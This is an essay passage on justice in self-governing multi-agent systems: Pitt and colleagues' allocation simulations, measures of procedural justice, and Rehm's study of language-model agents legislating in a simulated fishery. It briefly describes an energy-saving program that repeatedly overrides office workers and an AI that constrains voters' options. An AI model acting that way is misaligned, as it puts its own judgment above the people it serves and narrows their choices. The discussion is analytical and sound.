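The Gini index in these experiments also depends on what agents ask for, which may not be what they need. Suppose two homes each need 60 kilowatt-hours over a month. The honest one asks for 60 and gets 40. The other asks for 90 and gets 60. Each has received two thirds of what it asked for, so the index is 0, although the honest home is a third short of what it needs and the other has all it needs.

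To counter exaggerated demands, the canon of need favours the agent with the lowest average demand. Ospina and Sánchez explain that if similar agents need about the same amount over time, the one that has asked for least so far is most in need. An agent that exaggerates its demands therefore drops down this ranking.

This is a sensible deterrent among identical sensors, but it can punish the wrong people among homes. A household that runs a dialysis machine needs a lot of electricity every month, so its average demand is high and it would rank last under the canon of need.

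Ospina and Sánchez tested how well the deterrent works, using 27 compliant agents and 3 selfish ones over 500 rounds and repeating each experiment 50 times. The selfish agents cheated with a probability of 0.25, in some runs by exaggerating their demands and in others by taking more than their allocation. The methods compared included the original method of Pitt and colleagues, with self-set and with fixed weights, and a variant by Ospina and Sánchez that needs no vote on the weights. "Resource left" is the share of the common resource remaining at the end.

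| Method | Exaggerated demands: resource left | Gini index | Over-taking: resource left | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, self-set weights | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Original, fixed weights | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Variant by Ospina and Sánchez | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Agents did not benefit from exaggerating. Under the original method with self-set weights, selfish agents had an average utility of 0.15, compared with 0.47 for compliant agents. Self-set weights also preserved twice as much of the resource as fixed weights, which agrees with what Pitt and colleagues had found.

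But the variant did better than either just by dropping one of the three equality measures, the one that ranks agents by how often they have received anything. Ospina and Sánchez removed it because it lets agents that break the rules keep drawing from the pool. So the vote on weights may have been making up for a badly chosen measure. They admit that removing the measure weakens the social side of the model, and they would keep it where participation matters more than performance.

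The deterrent also gradually weakened as the group grew from 20 to 100 agents, even though there were still only three cheats. These cheats exaggerated at random, but agents in open systems often learn behaviours that help them meet their goals, as Lewis and Ekárt point out in *Social and Asocial Learning in Collective Action Problems*. A learning agent might discover, for example, that it benefits from exaggerating only on nights when it is near the front of the queue.

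Over-taking was far more destructive. With just three over-takers among thirty agents, nearly all of the resource was lost under every method, and satisfaction fell to about zero. The Gini index stayed low throughout because it measures what the head grants, not what agents take. With self-set weights, it was 0.01 both when 63% of the resource survived and when only 2% did.

Ospina and Sánchez had no penalties in their model, and they suggest adding some. Their method of distributive justice collapsed for lack of retributive justice. This is better evidence that the kinds of justice depend on one another than anything in the three original experiments, which Pitt and colleagues ran separately. The collapse was probably so complete because dissatisfied agents in this game stay and start taking too much themselves, whereas in the game of Pitt and colleagues they leave. Three cheats can therefore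 lead the other 27 to cheat too.

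## Later work on procedure and treatment, and systems that include AI

None of the three simulations tested procedural or interactional justice, and Pitt and colleagues point only to a rough stand-in for each. In the membership experiment, agents judged their cluster's size and compliance before voting, which Pitt and colleagues consider a rudimentary form of procedural justice. They warn, though, that an institution's "performance" has many aspects and is hard to measure or interpret.

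The satisfaction score, which stands in for interactional justice, measures what an agent received, not how the head behaved. If the head met agent 7's demand in full but refused to explain anything, agent 7's score would still go up.

### Why obey a mistaken ruling?

Suppose the meter at number 7 is faulty and records 3 kilowatt-hours when the home drew only 2, so the head fines the home. Number 7 knows that the ruling is wrong but cannot prove it. If homes may ignore any ruling they believe is mistaken, a home that did overdraw can escape its fine by falsely claiming the same, and the rules lose their force.

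The legal theorist Lawrence Solum, in *Procedural Justice* (2004), treats this as the hard problem of his subject. The easy problem is to reach accurate results at an acceptable cost. But no affordable procedure is always right, so a theory must also explain why the loser should comply with a mistaken ruling. Solum answers that the procedure must give the people it binds an adequate chance to take part, and must make the correct outcome as likely as possible. He denies that taking part matters only because it improves the outcome, or only because people like to be heard. On his view, the ruling has authority over number 7 only if number 7 had a right to take part in reaching it.

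Solum's view poses a problem for measuring procedural justice by satisfaction. If he is right, whether a household has to pay a fine depends on whether it had a proper hearing, regardless of how satisfied it is.

Pitt and colleagues also draw on John Rawls, who sorted procedures by whether there is a standard of fairness apart from the procedure itself:

- In *perfect* procedural justice there is such a standard and a method that is certain to meet it. If the homes agree that equal shares are fair, the software only has to divide by ten.
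- In *imperfect* procedural justice there is a standard but no method that is certain to meet it. Whether number 7 overdrew has a right answer that a meter check can miss.
- In *pure* procedural justice there is no standard apart from the procedure. If the homes draw lots for who charges a car first, whatever order comes out is the fair one.

The allocation method based on Rescher's canons is hard to classify. The members vote on the weights, and Pitt and colleagues want fairness to rest on the members' own agreement, which suggests the pure kind. But they then judge the result by the Gini index, which the members never chose.

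The psychologists Steven Blader and Tom Tyler, whom Pitt and colleagues also cite, hold that people judge a group's procedures in four ways. They consider decision-making and the treatment of members, both under the formal rules and by the people in authority. Pitt and colleagues call treatment by those in authority interpersonal justice, so the line between procedural and interactional justice is not firm.

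### Measuring a procedure

In a 2013 conference paper on procedural justice and "fitness for purpose", Pitt, Busquets and Riveret tried to turn these ideas into measures. A 2020 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine summarises the paper's three principles. The participation principle covers everything members purposefully do to govern themselves, including voting, and has separate measures for empowerment, inclusivity, representation and consultation. The transparency principle concerns how easily somebody can investigate a procedure and establish the facts. The balancing principle concerns whether benefits and burdens are in proportion.

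Measuring participation in several ways makes sense because a group can do well on one measure and badly on another. If all ten homes vote, turnout makes the group look fully inclusive, even if the head consults nobody between votes. Monitoring that uses 2 kilowatt-hours to prevent the loss of 1 would fail the balancing principle. But none of the three principles covers accuracy, the other half of Solum's answer, so a procedure could use few resources, be open to inspection and involve plenty of consultation, yet still fine the wrong home half the time.

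The 2020 article proposes a use for these measures. It borrows from Josiah Ober, a political scientist at Stanford University, the idea of a "zone of dignity", which it draws as a region on a plane. One axis is how much the institution taxes its members and the other is how tightly it controls them. Outside the zone there are four ways to fail:

| | Too much control | Too little control |
|---|---|---|
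| **Too much tax** | Exploitation | Devaluation: members get benefits without responsibilities |
| **Too little tax** | Stagnation: no resources for shared projects and no freedom to act alone | Fragmentation: factions take over |

The measures of procedural justice would determine an institution's position on this plane, and a higher-level rule could forbid any reform that takes it outside the zone or moves it too far in one step. The ten homes could not, for instance, go from no monitoring to nightly checks and expulsions in a single vote. The limit on step size brings back Artikis's distance between versions of the rules, which the later *Axiomatisation* rules had dropped. Somebody would still have to decide how empowerment, consultation and the other measures combine into a position on two axes, and a different choice could put the same institution inside or outside the zone.

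### Judging treatment together

Work on interactional justice reached the stage of simulation. In *Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources*, Pitt and Diaconescu describe a three-step process. Each agent first judges, by its own measures and experience, how well the institution treats it. The agents then share these judgements through a social network until they reach a collective one. If that is unfavourable, they change the rules. In the allocation game, an agent that stayed dissatisfied for long enough left, whereas here it first finds out whether others are dissatisfied too.

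The institution is meant to be "quasi-stable", a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. After a disturbance, a quasi-stable system settles into a different state from the one it started in, whereas a thermostat returns a room to its earlier temperature. Rawls used the same word for a well-ordered society, whose members reform its institutions when changed circumstances have made them unjust. The ten homes would be quasi-stable if equal shares worked until a hard winter and the residents, after arguing for a few weeks, settled on shares based on need.

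Pitt (2017) described the simulation in a talk that March. The agents had to allocate a scarce resource among themselves. When they formed opinions over a social network and by reference to shared values, the system was "rule-quasi stable", which presumably means that it could pass from one settled set of rules to another. The system collapsed when it depended on individual measures alone. Pitt called this work in progress, and his summary gives no figures, so it is weak evidence about how large or reliable the effect is.

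Pooling might help in the earlier example of three homes with only enough power for two, where one goes without each night. A home that judges only by its own evening will condemn the rules whenever its turn comes. If it talks to its neighbours, it learns that they are taking turns. But if the same home went without every night, there would still be two content homes and one unhappy one, just as under the rota. Counting the content and unhappy homes therefore does not show whether they are taking turns or one is being singled out. To find out, the homes have to compare their histories as well as how satisfied they are now.

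*Can justice be fair when it is blind?* applies the same process to leaders. Agents judge how a leader treats them, gather the opinions of others, and can start a revolution if the rules are too despotic. However, they can hold a leader to account only if they know enough about the state of the whole system. Agents in the 2013 model have no power to start a revolution.

Pitt and Diaconescu see the same obstacle in today's smart meters, which send household data to a company. They complain that customers can't opt out. If the ten homes can't see each other's data, none can tell whether its neighbours are doing better. Pitt and Diaconescu would treat the data as a second common pool, which the homes would govern by Ostrom's principles alongside the electricity. They are encouraged by Ober's argument that classical Athens outperformed rival city-states because it was unusually good at gathering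 what its citizens knew, acting on it together, and writing the lessons into law.

Making rules easy to change also carries a risk. Pitt describes a basic dilemma in which the rules must be loose enough for members to achieve their shared purposes, yet tight enough to stop a faction from taking control and running the system for itself. In Artikis's example, it took only two members to lower the voting threshold and then use the new threshold to get more turns on the processor.

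Pitt's later account of contributive justice also draws on interactional justice. In Technology and Society, he divides the opportunity to contribute into civic education, civic participation and civic dignity. He suggests that members could assess their own dignity through the interactional process, and that people have dignity if they consider themselves dignified. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that tricking people into decisions undermines their dignity, because people who have not discovered the trick would presumably still consider themselves dignified.

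### People and AI agents in one institution

In *Self-governing systems*, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025) consider groups in which people and AI systems agree on rules and apply them to each other, with no outside authority. They worry mainly that AI will take over supervisory and administrative roles. In the terms of the 2013 model, the head could be an AI. In one of their examples, an energy-saving program in a shared office keeps turning off the heating and lights, and the people who work there keep turning them back on.

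Voting would not necessarily protect the office workers. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober describe a pattern in which the computer sets the options and people only choose among them. For example, if the only options are 15 and 16 degrees, the workers could be cold whichever one they choose.

They list eight things that the rules of such a group should provide. One is a way to monitor compliance and settle disputes, with disciplinary procedures that members can appeal against. The 2013 experiments had no appeals, and this matters more when the head is an AI. Number 7 would need somebody other than the program that fined it to check the faulty meter. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober mention a proposed human right to a human decision, which would guarantee this in some cases.

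Consent has to be informed, meaningful and revocable, which means that members must understand what they are joining, take an active part and get something back, and be able to withdraw at will. Agents in the simulations could leave a cluster, but a household can hardly give up its electricity supply, so consent is revocable for the ten homes only if a home that leaves the pool can buy power elsewhere.

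The biggest change is that the members no longer count equally. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober argue that human values take priority over any others in the group as long as AI systems are not persons. They point out that automatic termination for breaking a rule would affect an AI differently from a person. A designer who followed them would therefore need at least two classes of member in the formal model, with different sanctions and probably different powers. The harder problem is knowing whose values an AI represents, since a battery controller might serve the ten homes or the company that sold it to them. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober also leave open what part, if any, AI should have in choosing the constitution.

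Pitt, Mertzani and Ober also warn about measurement. If four things affect an outcome and the measure covers only two, members will control those two and neglect the others. A measure also stops being informative once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). These warnings apply to the programme's own measures. Meeting demands in full raises satisfaction, for example, but a head whose job depended on how many it met in full would do best to serve the smallest first, and the largest households would go short every night. They recommend that members be able to change the measures as well as the rules, but this helps only if the people who are losing out can get the others to notice.

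### Language models that write their own laws

*Self-governing systems* contains no experiment. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave groups of language-model agents a simulated fishery and let them write their own laws. The study tests self-made rules but not the five kinds of justice.

Five agents fish the same lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish they leave double in number before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units a round, so the group needs 35. An agent that cannot cover its needs from its catch or savings starves and drops out permanently.

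After each catch the agents talk, and any of them may propose a law written as a short Python program. A law can cap catches, impose fines, move savings around or expel a member. Software runs each program on a copy of the fishery, sends faulty programs back for repair, and shows voters a preview of the effects. A law passes by majority vote and then stays in force. In the 2013 model, members instead pick from a list of methods that the designer wrote in advance.

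Rehm used eight models from four providers and ran each condition 40 times. The control groups could talk but not legislate. A run counted as "intact" if the group completed all 12 rounds and nobody starved.

| Condition | Sustainable catch per round (need: 35) | Intact without laws | Intact with self-made laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
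| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, the rate of intact survival was 22.5 percentage points higher with self-government. Rehm paired each run with a control run. Only the self-governing group stayed intact in 12 pairs, and only the control group did in 3. The p-value is 0.035, but it rises to 0.211 after correction for the six tests Rehm ran, so the difference could be due to chance. The control groups also had no laws, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having laws from the effect of the agents making them. The membership experiment of Pitt and colleagues has the same limitation.

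The duress condition is the closest to what Pitt and colleagues mean by an economy of scarcity, since the lake supplies exactly what five agents need on average over the 12 rounds. Self-government made no difference to intact survival there, although the test is harsher than theirs because there is nothing to spare. In *Collective Intelligence and Algorithmic Governance of Socio-Technical Systems*, Pitt, Busquets and colleagues (2014) had already extended their account to systems that shift between abundance, scarcity and crisis, and argued that members must be able to choose rules to suit each. Rehm's agents could do this but rarely did so in time.

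Under fatal scarcity, a full lake yields 28 units, enough to feed four agents but not five, so the group must either live on savings from the early rounds or shrink. The agents often proposed expelling members but almost always voted the proposals down. Of the 118 expulsion bills whose previews listed who would be expelled, 91 would have removed two or more members, and only one of those passed. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and led to the only intact run in that condition. A group can therefore expel nearly everyone and still count as intact, which makes "intact" a good example of the kind of measure that Pitt, Mertzani and Ober warn about.

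In Rehm's experiments, a starting treasury of 100 units and extended reasoning separately raised intact survival under fatal scarcity to 27.5%, or 11 of 40 runs. Ten of the 11 successful groups with the treasury kept all five members, whereas all 11 with extended reasoning succeeded by getting rid of members, a major difference for distributive justice. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, the rate was 15%, and the difference from majority rule could be due to chance. This result does not support the idea that participation helps a group survive a crisis.

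The wording of the ballot strongly affected the vote. Rehm took one expulsion law from a run and put it to voters again with small changes. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen in a later round, so that the preview showed no effects. Most voters were not fooled by the delay, since two thirds of those who saw the usual one-sentence summary of the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons. Whoever designs the preview has a lot of influence over the outcome, and the 2013 model has no rule about how the head should present a proposal.

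Rehm came closest to testing a principle of justice by adding a note to some ballots stating that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The bill being voted on met none of these requirements. The note reduced support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, and support fell in all eight models. A different note, stating that the removed agent would not survive, reduced support by only 10 points. So these agents respond to due process when a ballot mentions it. But Rehm tested the due process note only on isolated ballots, not in running groups. In a group facing fatal scarcity, a rule that blocks expulsions might cause more agents to starve.
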